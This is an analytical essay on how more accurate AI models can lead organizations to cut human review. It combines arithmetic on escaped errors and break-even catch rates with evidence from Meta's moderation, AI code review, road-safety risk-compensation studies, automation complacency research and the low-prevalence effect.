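# Risk compensation when better AI models reduce organizational vigilance

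## Why a better model can lead an organization to check less

Risk compensation means taking more risk, or less care, because a system has become safer or seems to have. It is also called the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car-safety rules. Something similar can happen when an organization uses an AI model to make or draft decisions and a new version makes fewer mistakes. Reviewers have less reason to check the output carefully, and their managers have less reason to pay for the checking. If checking falls far enough, at least as many mistakes get through as before.

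Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is relying less on human content moderators as its AI improves. It has long used AI to detect spam and abuse, and has also paid people at firms such as Accenture to review posts, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta’s Apps With AI* (Meta, 2026) announced in March 2026 that more advanced systems would take over work once they "consistently" outperformed current methods, and that Meta would rely less on outside vendors. In early tests, the new systems found twice as much adult solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Language models have already replaced about half of human review requests, and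 Meta plans to reach 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which summarizes a Financial Times story.

In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that some moderation teams had shrunk to about half their old size. They said the AI removed legitimate posts, especially in languages other than English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes fixed (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, since the average can improve while the remaining mistakes become harder to undo. An outside count suggests a problem, with the monitoring group Repro Uncensored logging 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms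 in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026 (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026). But the count does not separate wrongful takedowns from justified ones, and it may partly reflect how many people report to the group.

*Oversight* is what an organization does to find and stop a model's errors: human review, monitoring, audits, staffing and the rules for them. The *error rate* is the share of a model's outputs or actions that are wrong before anyone checks them. The *catch rate* is the share of those errors that oversight finds and stops in time, and an *escaped error* is one that it doesn't. If a mistaken account ban costs a shopkeeper a week's sales before an appeal succeeds, the error has escaped, even though it was eventually corrected. Oversight would have caught the error if a moderator had spotted the ban before it took effect.

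### Five responses to a better model

Attention can decline without anyone deciding to check less. A reviewer who has confirmed several hundred correct outputs in a row tends to look less closely at the next. *Automation complacency* means monitoring an automated system less than its failures warrant, usually after it has proved reliable. *Automation bias* means following an automated recommendation instead of one's own judgment, even when the recommendation is wrong. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a radiologist who, after a hundred scans with a very accurate AI, is confirming its readings instead of evaluating the images.

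Reviewers may also choose to put in less effort, sometimes because careful reading now finds fewer errors. When the error rate drops from 10% to 2%, an hour of careful reading turns up a fifth as many errors but is just as tedious. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a paper on people's ability to supervise AI agents, describes how experienced developers take shortcuts by trusting that an agent will do what its plan says and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Having more work to review also leads people to check less carefully. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that code output per engineer at the company grew 200% in a year, and that customers say many proposed changes are skimmed rather than read closely.

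Checking also depends on the budget, which is set by managers rather than reviewers. *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (Victoria University of Wellington, 2026) reports that a senior manager at a large multinational told researchers the goal was to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. The cut was only planned, and engineers do much besides checking, but they are also the people who would notice when generated code was wrong. Whether such a cut makes sense depends partly on how the safeguards interact. Two safeguards are *substitutes* when improving one lowers the value of adding more of the other. For example, a sprinkler system may make a night watchman less worth hiring. They are *complements* when improving one raises that value, as when a better smoke alarm makes a nearby fire crew more useful.

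An organization may also give riskier work to a model with a good record. A model that drafted refunds for a clerk to sign may begin issuing small refunds by itself, then large ones. The organization may not have relaxed its checks on any single refund, but the model now handles more of them and each mistake costs more.

Finally, people can gradually stop following procedures even when the written rules don't change. Suppose a rule requires two people to approve each change, and in a busy week one person approves for both. Nothing goes wrong, so it happens again. *Normalization of deviance* occurs when a group comes to accept departures from its own safety standard because nothing bad has followed. *Practical drift* is the slow separation of everyday practice from written procedure. A more accurate model speeds this up because it lengthens the periods without a bad outcome.

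These responses reinforce one another. On a smaller team, each reviewer has more output to check, which encourages skimming, and reviewers who no longer do the work lose practice at it. The World Economic Forum article argues that oversight risk rises with capability. It leaves open whether the loss in oversight outweighs the improvement in the model, which determines whether anyone is worse off.

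### Counting escaped errors

Checking less can be reasonable, because review takes time that people could spend on other work, and some of it accomplishes very little. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that over 19% of the software company's code changes go out with no human reviewer. Downtime from breaking changes fell 35% while the number of deployments doubled, so downtime per deployment fell by about two-thirds. The figures are the company's own and cover all its changes, including those that people reviewed. The AI reviewer also handles the easier changes, because it does not approve large ones. Even so, the company cut human review while the harm it measured went down.

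So what matters is the number of escaped errors, and how much damage they do. The number follows from an accounting identity:

escaped errors = volume × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Harm is the number of errors that escape review multiplied by the average damage per escaped error. For example, an organization's model might make 10,000 decisions a month with an error rate of 10%, or 1,000 errors. If reviewers catch 80% of them, 200 escape. A new model reduces the error rate to 2%, or 200 errors. If reviewers still catch 80%, 40 escape. If the organization stops checking, all 200 escape, the same number as before.

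The expected safety gain here is 160 fewer escaped errors a month. The *offset* is the amount by which changed behavior reduces that gain, and it can be smaller than the gain, equal to it or larger.

| Situation | Decisions | Model errors | Catch rate | Escaped errors | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10,000 | 1,000 | 80% | 200 | – |
| New model, same catch rate | 10,000 | 200 | 80% | 40 | none |
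| New model, weaker checking | 10,000 | 200 | 50% | 100 | 38% |
| New model, no checking | 10,000 | 200 | 0% | 200 | 100% |
| New model, triple volume, same catch rate | 30,000 | 600 | 80% | 120 | 50% |
| New model, triple volume, no checking | 30,000 | 600 | 0% | 600 | 350% |

If people used to make the extra 20,000 decisions in the triple-volume rows by hand, they made mistakes too, and a fair comparison subtracts those mistakes. If nobody made those decisions before, the organization gets the benefit of them along with the extra errors.

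The identity also shows why a better model and more checking are often substitutes. Raising the catch rate by one percentage point stops ten errors a month with the old model but only two with the new one. But if the new model does work in which each escaped error causes more than five times as much damage, the extra point of checking is worth more than before.

The identity can be applied to figures published by the team that develops Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, explains that Claude writes about 90% of the product's code and that an automatic classifier decides whether a change needs approval from two people, one or none. The team deliberately minimizes human review time and watches the rates of incidents and of reverts, meaning changes it has to undo. If those rates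 rise, Wang writes, "we haven't saved human time, we've only moved it." From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Twice as many changes at 60% of the old revert rate would make 1.2 times as many reverts. Both published figures are lower bounds, so the true total could be somewhat higher or lower, but it is quite possible that changes became safer on average while the number of bad ones rose. Reverts also count only the errors that someone noticed, which is a real limitation on a team where nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports.

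### The break-even catch rate

How far can checking fall before the organization is back where it started? Let *d* be the old catch rate, *r* the factor by which the error rate fell, and *v* the factor by which volume grew. Write *N* for the old volume, *e* for the old error rate and *c* for the new catch rate. Escaped errors stay level when

*vN* × (*e*/*r*) × (1 − *c*) = *N* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

*N* and *e* cancel, which leaves the break-even catch rate:

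*c* = 1 − *r*(1 − *d*)/*v*

If errors fall fivefold, the old catch rate was 80% and volume is unchanged, *c* is zero, as in the example above. If volume triples, *c* is 1 − (5 × 0.2)/3, or 67%. The 30,000 decisions then contain 600 errors, and reviewers have to catch 400 of them to keep the number that escape at 200. If *c* is negative, fewer errors escape than before even with no checking.

When volume grows faster than the error rate falls, checking has to catch a larger share of errors to keep the number it misses from rising. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, describes a hypothetical review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI (*v* = 3), while better screening halves its error rate (*r* = 2). Harmful approvals rise by half. If the agency had a further check that used to catch 80% of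 them, that check would now need to catch 87% to let through no more than before.

Organizations that checked well before can cut less checking without letting more errors through, because they let so few through to begin with. With the same fivefold improvement over 10,000 decisions, the new model makes 200 errors instead of 1,000. An organization that caught 80% of the old model's errors missed 200, so it could stop checking and be no worse off. One that caught 95% missed 50, and must still catch 75% of the new model's errors to match that. One that caught 99% missed only 10, and must catch 95%. It could stop checking only if the new model had a hundredth of the old error rate. A hospital or airline that caught nearly every error can therefore cut much less than an office whose reviewers approved most work with little scrutiny, even if both install the same model.

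Meta's modest 13% improvement leaves little room for weaker checks. It corresponds to an *r* of about 1.15, with human reviewers rather than an older model as the baseline. Suppose, for illustration, that later checks used to stop half of all wrongful removals in time. At the same volume, they would still have to stop about 43% to keep the number that get through from rising. A small decline in how well people can get mistakes reversed would cancel the gain, so the employees' complaint about appeals matters to the result at least as much as the test scores do.

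Break-even is only a comparison with the past. It treats all errors as equally harmful, but if the average escaped error now does *h* times the damage, *v* × *h* can replace *v* in the formula. It also ignores the time spent checking. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) includes that time by asking how many minutes a worker should spend on each AI draft when an escaped error takes a known amount of time to deal with later. In one example, an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with if it escapes. Checking then saves time overall only while the error rate is above about 0.85%. Above that level, a worker who knows the true error rate lets through errors in about 0.85% of drafts, however good the model is. Lijo's formula gives about 12 minutes of checking per draft at a 10% error rate and about 4 minutes at 2%, with about 85 escapes per 10,000 drafts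 either way. The reduced checking fully offsets the drop in the model's errors, so the whole improvement goes into saved time, even though nobody has been careless. The exact result depends on an assumption about how quickly steady searching finds errors, and under other assumptions the escape rate drifts as the model improves.

In this model, a worker who underestimates the error rate checks too little. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer checking AI-written financial briefs, each with nine figures. When its instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment is weak evidence about human reviewers, but it separates the effect of a wrong belief from those of fatigue and boredom.

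The weaker part of the arithmetic is the figure of 40 escapes under "unchanged" checking, which assumes that reviewers catch the same share of the new model's errors as of the old one's. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, similarly multiplies miss rates to calculate that if a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%, 6% get past both. Radpour stresses that this holds only if the two do not tend to miss the same hazards. Suppose the improved model no longer makes the 800 errors that reviewers used to catch, but still makes the 200 that they used to miss. Even if the reviewers work as hard as before, their catch rate drops to zero and 200 errors escape. If the improvement instead removed the errors that were hardest to catch first, reviewers might catch everything that was left. Real cases presumably fall in between, but *Flow-by-Flow* gives a reason to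 expect results closer to the worse case, since human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often.

An organization therefore has to measure both the new error rate and the new catch rate on its own work, which takes a lot of checking. In Lijo's example, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85% requires auditing 352 drafts of the same kind of work and finding no errors.

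## Risk compensation: what Peltzman claimed and what later studies found

Most research on offsets concerns cars. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a windshield that resists penetration, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would be 20% higher without such devices, so they should have cut deaths by about a sixth. But in 1975 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, concluded that the rules had not affected the highway death rate. According to the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), this was the result he put forward "most confidently".

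### The driver's choice

Peltzman assumed that drivers choose how hard to drive, whereas the engineering estimate assumes that they drive a safer car exactly as they drove the old one. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a textbook chapter, quotes Peltzman comparing the driver's choice to the one between leisure and income. A driver can have more speed and thrills only by giving up some safety. Peltzman called what the driver gains "driving intensity", which in the textbook covers fast starts, incomplete stops, overtaking and searching for a song at the wheel. A safer car lowers the risk of each unit of intensity, so drivers choose more intensity. They then crash more often, although each crash is less likely to kill the people inside. Pedestrians face the extra crashes without any of the added protection.

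The textbook turns this into a small model. Let *x* be the risk of an accident and *S* the safety of the car, and let intensity equal *S* × *x*, so that a safer car allows more intensity at the same risk. The driver likes intensity and dislikes risk, and in the simplest case satisfaction is

(1 − *x*) × *Sx*

With *S* = 1, satisfaction is highest at a risk of 50% and an intensity of 0.5. (The risk is unrealistically high to make the graph readable.) Suppose the car becomes twice as safe, so that *S* = 2. Doubling *S* doubles satisfaction at every level of risk, so the best level is still 50%. The driver therefore doubles intensity to 1 and is exactly as likely to crash as before. An engineer who assumed intensity would stay at 0.5 would have predicted that the risk would fall to 25%.

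The full offset comes from this particular formula. Each increase in intensity now adds less risk, which is a reason to take more risk, but the driver is also better off overall, which is a reason to want more safety. Here the two effects cancel. If traffic instead made any intensity above 0.6 useless, the driver of the safer car would stop at 0.6, with a risk of 30%. Risk would then fall by 20 percentage points rather than the 25 the engineer expected, an offset of only 20%. Theory gives a reason to expect some response, but its size has to be measured.

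Peltzman's data suggested that drivers' response cancelled nearly all of the rules' safety benefit. In the data over time, the rules appeared to save some car occupants but increase pedestrian deaths and nonfatal accidents. Comparisons between places at a single time did not show this pattern. *Behavioural and Analytical Considerations in Transport Safety Policy* also points out a gap in the reasoning about pedestrians, who should take more care if drivers become more reckless.

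Peltzman attributed only part of the missing reduction in deaths to riskier driving, and the rest to safety that buyers would have demanded without any rules. If manufacturers would have sold most of the devices anyway, requiring them saves few lives even when nobody drives faster. Peltzman (2007), in *Regulation and the Wealth of Nations*, still distinguished these two effects. So if a rule has no effect on deaths, that does not prove that drivers offset all the added safety by taking more risks.

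### The dispute over Peltzman's data

Safety researchers criticized the statistics within two years. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had combined deaths that should have been separated and had used poor proxies for some of the causes. When Robertson accounted for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and dropped the distorting measures, the same model indicated that regulation had reduced deaths and left pedestrian deaths unchanged. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reports more basic problems: some of the explanatory variables were correlated, important ones were missing, and the equations proved unstable when the critic reconstructed them.

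Economists who repeated Peltzman's analysis mostly found a smaller offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the safety gains from engineering far outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) used a richer data set and found little or no offset.

Peltzman has since conceded much of the statistical point. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he calls his seat-belt research "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He also maintains that his critics accept the theory and dispute only the size of the response in particular cases. That is fair to Crandall and Graham, who did find a response, but it overstates Robertson's agreement, since Robertson found no evidence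 of riskier driving.

### Risk homeostasis

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim than Peltzman. In his *risk homeostasis theory*, as the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) describes it, people have a target level of risk that depends on what they expect to gain and lose from safe and unsafe behavior. They adjust their behavior until the actual accident rate matches the target. If a road becomes safer, they drive faster or take some other risk, and losses return to their previous level. Wilde's theory therefore predicts a 100% offset for every safety measure that doesn't change the target, while Peltzman's allows an offset of any size. If Wilde is right, the only lasting way to reduce accidents is to change how much risk people want.

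When Sweden and Iceland switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, planners expected more deaths for a while, but deaths fell substantially. *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a for-and-against debate by Wilde, Robertson and Pless, argues on the "for" side that drivers overestimated the new danger and took more care, then relaxed when they found that the roads were safer than they had feared. This supports the idea that people respond to perceived risk, but it doesn't show that they return to a fixed level of risk.

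The long-run figures are harder to reconcile with a fixed level of accident risk. In the United States, deaths per mile were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988, according to Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*. They were more than nine times as high on some minor rural roads as on urban interstate highways. Wilde's theory concerns accidents per hour of driving, but Evans argues that no reasonable conversion from miles to hours could account for differences that large. He quotes Smeed, who argued in 1949 that better roads will nearly always tempt motorists to go faster, but that there is no reason why the number of accidents should stay exactly the same.

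Supporters had two replies. Adams, in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, considered the theory plausible but untestable, because nobody can measure a target level of risk or add up every kind of accident loss. A fall in road deaths cannot refute the theory if people may be taking their risks elsewhere, but the same difficulty leaves no strong grounds for believing it. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, suggested that full compensation may appear only where people can offset a change in risk through their own behavior. In their driving simulation, where participants could do so, some behaviors changed by more than full compensation required.

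### Brakes, belts, racing cars and helmets

Evans proposed a neutral way to describe how people respond to safety measures. If engineers expect a safety gain of *G* when nobody changes behavior, the actual gain is (1 + *f*) × *G*, where *f* represents the response. An *f* of zero means no offset, −0.5 means half the gain disappears, and −1 means all of it does. Evans sorted 24 comparisons this way and found examples across the whole range, including measures that reduced safety and a few that may have worked better than expected.

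Evans and Herman found a partial offset in an experiment that asked drivers in a stationary car to judge the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming one. The researchers sometimes restricted the car's acceleration. Full acceleration gave drivers an extra half-second of safety margin, but they used up 0.37 seconds of it, or 74%, by accepting shorter gaps.

The best-known field test concerned anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver keeps control and usually stops sooner. Cars with them did better on test tracks, and one forecast from German crash data was that fitting them to every car would prevent 10–15% of severe crashes. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, the German researchers Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested the prediction from risk homeostasis that the brakes would not reduce accidents at all. German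 insurers had seen higher crash rates in cars with anti-lock brakes, but buyers of safer cars may differ from other drivers, so the team randomly assigned taxi drivers in Munich to cars with and without the brakes.

In the Munich taxis, some kinds of crash became rarer and others more common, with no net change. Drivers with the new brakes seemed less cautious on snow and ice than the brakes justified. The offset was therefore complete in the number of crashes but smaller in the harm done, because the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were milder than those they prevented.

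A US experiment by the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, found no significant difference between anti-lock and conventional brakes on any measure of how people drove. Each participant borrowed one of six instrumented cars for two months, one month with each type of brake. The study was small, and a month may be too short for habits to change. Taxi drivers also have more to gain from a faster trip than people driving a borrowed car.

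Laws requiring people to wear seat belts offer a test with far more data. US states adopted them at different times, starting in December 1984. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, compared belt use and deaths across the states from 1983 to 1997. Belts protect only the people wearing them, so if belted drivers take more risks, deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should rise as belt use does. Cohen and Einav found no significant rise. Deaths inside cars fell, and they estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save roughly 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year.

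Cohen and Einav's analysis also explains why some earlier studies seemed to support Peltzman. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so places with high belt use can still have many deaths. In a simple comparison between states, belts appear to increase deaths among the people who wear them. That result reverses when Cohen and Einav compare each state with itself over time. The protective effect nearly doubles when they use only the changes in belt use that the laws brought about. The resulting estimate is still well below the federal government's figure of 5,536 lives saved, but riskier driving is only one possible reason. Another is that cautious people, who are more likely to obey a belt law, may already have had fewer serious crashes.

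In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the work with data up to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5–9%. Most estimates for people outside cars again showed no effect. But when the researchers gave populous states more weight, three of four estimates pointed to more deaths outside cars after a state moved to stricter enforcement. These results are consistent with a small offset but not a full one.

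Racing drivers respond much more. Pope and Tollison's 2010 study found that a compulsory head-and-neck restraint in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers while accidents per race increased, as the Fraser Institute reports. Drivers plainly took more risks, which wrecked more cars but cancelled almost none of the protection from injury. Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* cites this study and a 2007 one by Sobel and Nesbit as unusually strong evidence of compensation. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found a full offset in Formula One, where safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

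Bicycle helmets seem to produce little or no offset. *Risk compensation theory should be subject to systematic reviews* (Thompson, 2002) called for researchers to assess the evidence as a whole, and *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia et al., 2019) did so for helmets. Of the 23 studies reviewed, 18 did not support the idea that helmet use is associated with riskier cycling, three were mixed, and two supported it, both from the same laboratory. Helmet wearers rode more safely in many of the studies, but this may be partly because careful people choose to wear helmets. The review is therefore better evidence against a large offset than evidence that helmets make people more careful.

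An average effect near zero can also hide a group that responds strongly. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* used a year of national records from Israel and found that cars with certain safety systems had more speeding tickets. But the link held only for cars that also had parking tickets. The researchers took parking tickets as a sign of drivers prone to breaking rules, and such drivers might have sped in any car.

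### The lulling effect

The US government required child-resistant caps on aspirin from 1972. In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), the economist W. Kip Viscusi found no drop in aspirin poisonings among young children that the caps could explain, and a rise in poisonings from other painkillers. Viscusi argued that the caps had lulled parents into taking less care. A parent who trusts the cap may leave the bottle within reach, and one who finds it awkward may leave it off. Like Peltzman's evidence, Viscusi's is weakened by its reliance on national trends that other things could have changed. But the parents' behavior is closer than speeding to that of a reviewer who comes to trust an AI model, because the parent isn't seeking a thrill and may not know that anything has changed. A driver who looks away from the road because the car is steering itself responds in much the same way.

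Painted crosswalks may have a similar effect. In a study by Herms that Evans describes, cars hit 177 people in 400 painted crosswalks and 31 in 400 unpainted ones over five years. More people used the painted crosswalks, but the risk there was still about twice as high after adjusting for that. Evans attributes this to the paint making pedestrians feel safe without making drivers more careful. If so, pedestrians' reduced caution more than offset any protection the paint gave them.

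### When the offset is large

People have to notice a safety improvement before they can respond to it. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* says that better brakes invite people to drive faster but shatterproof windscreens don't. Evans found no case in which road users measurably responded to a change they could not see, such as a reinforcing beam inside a car door. Several devices required by the 1960s rules were barely noticeable in ordinary driving, which is a further reason to doubt that drivers offset the rules' full safety benefit.

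Drivers also notice seat belts, so if noticing were enough, belts would have had a larger effect on driving. Evans's explanation is that drivers feel the effect of better brakes on every trip, whereas a belt matters only in a crash, which they hardly expect to have. Racing drivers do expect crashes. In the Indianapolis 500, they died at about 1,400 times the rate of ordinary drivers per mile. This may be why Formula One drivers responded most to changes that made a crash more survivable, which ordinary drivers seem to ignore.

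The payoff from taking more risk also has to be high. A little more speed can win a race. Trammell, whose essay models an AI developer deciding how capable a system to release, contrasts racing with commercial flying. Flying recklessly would save passengers only a few minutes and a little money, so airlines have almost nothing to gain by giving up safety. Ordinary driving lies somewhere in between.

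The third condition is that someone else bears the harm. Drivers who run a greater risk of hitting pedestrians save time and bear only part of the harm themselves. This condition has the least support in the road data, since the seat-belt studies mostly found no extra deaths outside cars. Racing drivers also compensate heavily, even though much of the danger is to themselves. The condition may matter more for whether an offset is acceptable than for how large it is, because drivers can reasonably trade some of their own safety for speed, but not a pedestrian's.

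All three conditions can hold for organizations. A manager can read that a model's error rate has halved and cut the review budget as a result, whereas drivers don't consult national crash figures before choosing a speed. An improvement too small for any reviewer to notice can still reduce checking. The payoff is also easier to calculate. Evans doubted that ordinary drivers weigh a few seconds against the risk of death, because many are in no hurry, but accepted that an employer paying a driver by the hour knows what the time is worth. A company paying reviewers also knows what their time is worth. The savings from fewer reviewers appear in its accounts at once, while missed errors may appear late or never. Many of those errors also harm outsiders, as when a platform wrongly bans a shopkeeper, although the company bears some of the cost through lawsuits and lost customers.

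The idea of a target level of risk applies to an organization only by analogy. A driver sees the road, sets the speed and could be hurt in a crash. In a company, a reviewer sees the errors, a manager decides how many reviewers to employ and a customer suffers the consequences, so no single person feels the risk and adjusts to it. The sizes of the offsets found in road studies don't transfer either, because the margin a driver leaves at a junction doesn't predict how many reviewers a company will cut. A company can also write down how much checking a task requires and have someone else verify that it happens, which parents and drivers rarely do.

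## How reliable automation weakens human monitoring

As a system becomes more reliable, its reviewers can catch a smaller share of its errors, even if their employer keeps the same rules and staff and they have good reason to do the job well. Psychologists have long studied two causes. People with several tasks look less often at the one that rarely goes wrong, and people searching for something rare tend to miss it when it appears. Most of the experiments involve simulated cockpits or X-rayed luggage rather than AI models.

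### Attention to systems that rarely fail

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of automation complacency. Forty people used a flight simulator on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants had to spot any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at spotting the malfunctions it missed than those with the variable one.

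When people only had to monitor, they spotted failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. So the problem seems to come more from other work competing for attention than from an inability to stay alert for half an hour. A clerk who approves an AI model's refunds between phone calls is in a riskier position than one who only checks refunds.

The experiment is weaker evidence about better models than it may seem. It compared constant reliability with changing reliability, and some of the constant routines were consistently poor. People relaxed around a predictable system, which doesn't prove that they relax further as its failures become rarer.

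In two studies reported in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007), people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. As the system became more reliable, participants trusted it more and monitored it less well, and at realistic levels of reliability their monitoring was severely impaired. Monitoring also got worse with experience and with more demanding displays. One test measured whether people noticed a single failure over three sessions, a task similar to checking a very accurate AI model.

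*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), the dissertation behind that paper, adds that people who reported more trust in automation were worse monitors overall. Trust may have led them to look less, but looking less may also have raised their trust, since someone who rarely looks sees few failures.

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Parasuraman and Manzey, argues that complacency and automation bias both depend on where people direct their attention. A busy operator attends to the manual tasks and neglects the automated one. Someone with a decision aid may likewise neglect information that would contradict it, and so miss a problem the aid didn't flag or follow wrong advice. Which of these happens, and how often, depends on the person, the situation and the automation.

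Complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which also affects teams. An organization therefore can't rely on senior reviewers, a second signature or a reminder to "check carefully". Practice in which the automation fails may work better than ordinary practice, because it gives people a reason to monitor it.

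Some experiments have found no loss of vigilance. Results from a simulated air traffic control task did not support the researchers' prediction that people would be less alert and notice fewer conflicts between aircraft when a computer helped detect them. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested 16 volunteers from ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, and found that their minds did not wander more when automation was more reliable. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the result fits the idea that operators shift their attention to other work rather than daydream.

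The amount of work a system automates also matters. Automation can gather information, interpret it, choose an action or carry it out. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments ranked systems by how much of this work they did and compared that ranking with people's performance, using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones. More automation went with better performance while the automation worked (+0.51) and worse performance when it failed and people had to take over (−0.34). Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall.

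The trade-off looked much steeper in experiments that compared automation that only interprets information with automation that also chooses what to do. The figures in those experiments were +0.68 and −0.90. If this is right, users are less ready to step in when a model recommends a decision than when it only summarizes the evidence. But the −0.90 comes from only two experiments, most of the 18 experiments used students, and a ranking does not show how large the losses were. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that the ranking method can support conclusions about performance, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

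### Bainbridge's ironies

Ten years before the first complacency experiment, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why monitoring is a poor job to leave to people. She wrote mainly about factories and chemical plants, with some examples from aircraft. She pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. Usually that means watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong.

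Watching for something that almost never happens is very hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance research from 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person can keep watching a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a reviewer might tick a box to confirm having read an AI model's output without taking it in.

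Taking over from automation is also hard. Skills decline without use, so experienced operators may lose theirs after years of monitoring. Operators also need a current picture of the process, and those who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build one. An operator who has only been monitoring doesn't have that picture when suddenly required to act. People also usually take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. Companies that use AI for the work that junior staff used to learn from could face the same problem.

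Bainbridge's most troubling point for AI review is that a person may have to monitor a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. Bainbridge called telling which of its decisions are wrong "an impossible task". A reviewer can still judge whether a decision looks acceptable, and some work is much easier to check than to do. For example, a clerk can confirm an invoice total without being able to write the software that produced it. The argument is therefore strongest where checking an answer takes as much knowledge as finding one.

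Operators who handle frequent alarms get practice during normal work. The most successful automated systems rarely need anyone to step in, so they may need the greatest investment in operator training. A company that cuts training because its model rarely fails may therefore be cutting it where it is most needed.

### Why people miss rare errors

Even a reviewer who looks at every output is likely to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*, prevalence being the share of cases that contain the thing someone is looking for. Wolfe and colleagues first demonstrated it in a laboratory search task in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in that task missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. WBUR (2011) reports an example from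 one of Wolfe's talks. Someone checking 40 X-rayed bags, 20 of which contain weapons, might miss four weapons, but might miss eight or nine if the same 20 bags were among 1,000.

Professionals at work also miss a higher percentage of what they are looking for when it is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session, where half the cases had cancer. They missed a much lower percentage of the cancers than radiologists had during normal work. Airport screeners show the same effect, and drivers notice fewer hazards when hazards are rare, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports.

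People can miss fewer targets even as their miss rate rises. In Wolfe's laboratory task, people viewing 1,000 images would miss 35 of the 500 targets at 50% prevalence and three of the ten targets at 1% prevalence. The number of misses would fall because targets became 50 times rarer while the miss rate rose only about fourfold.

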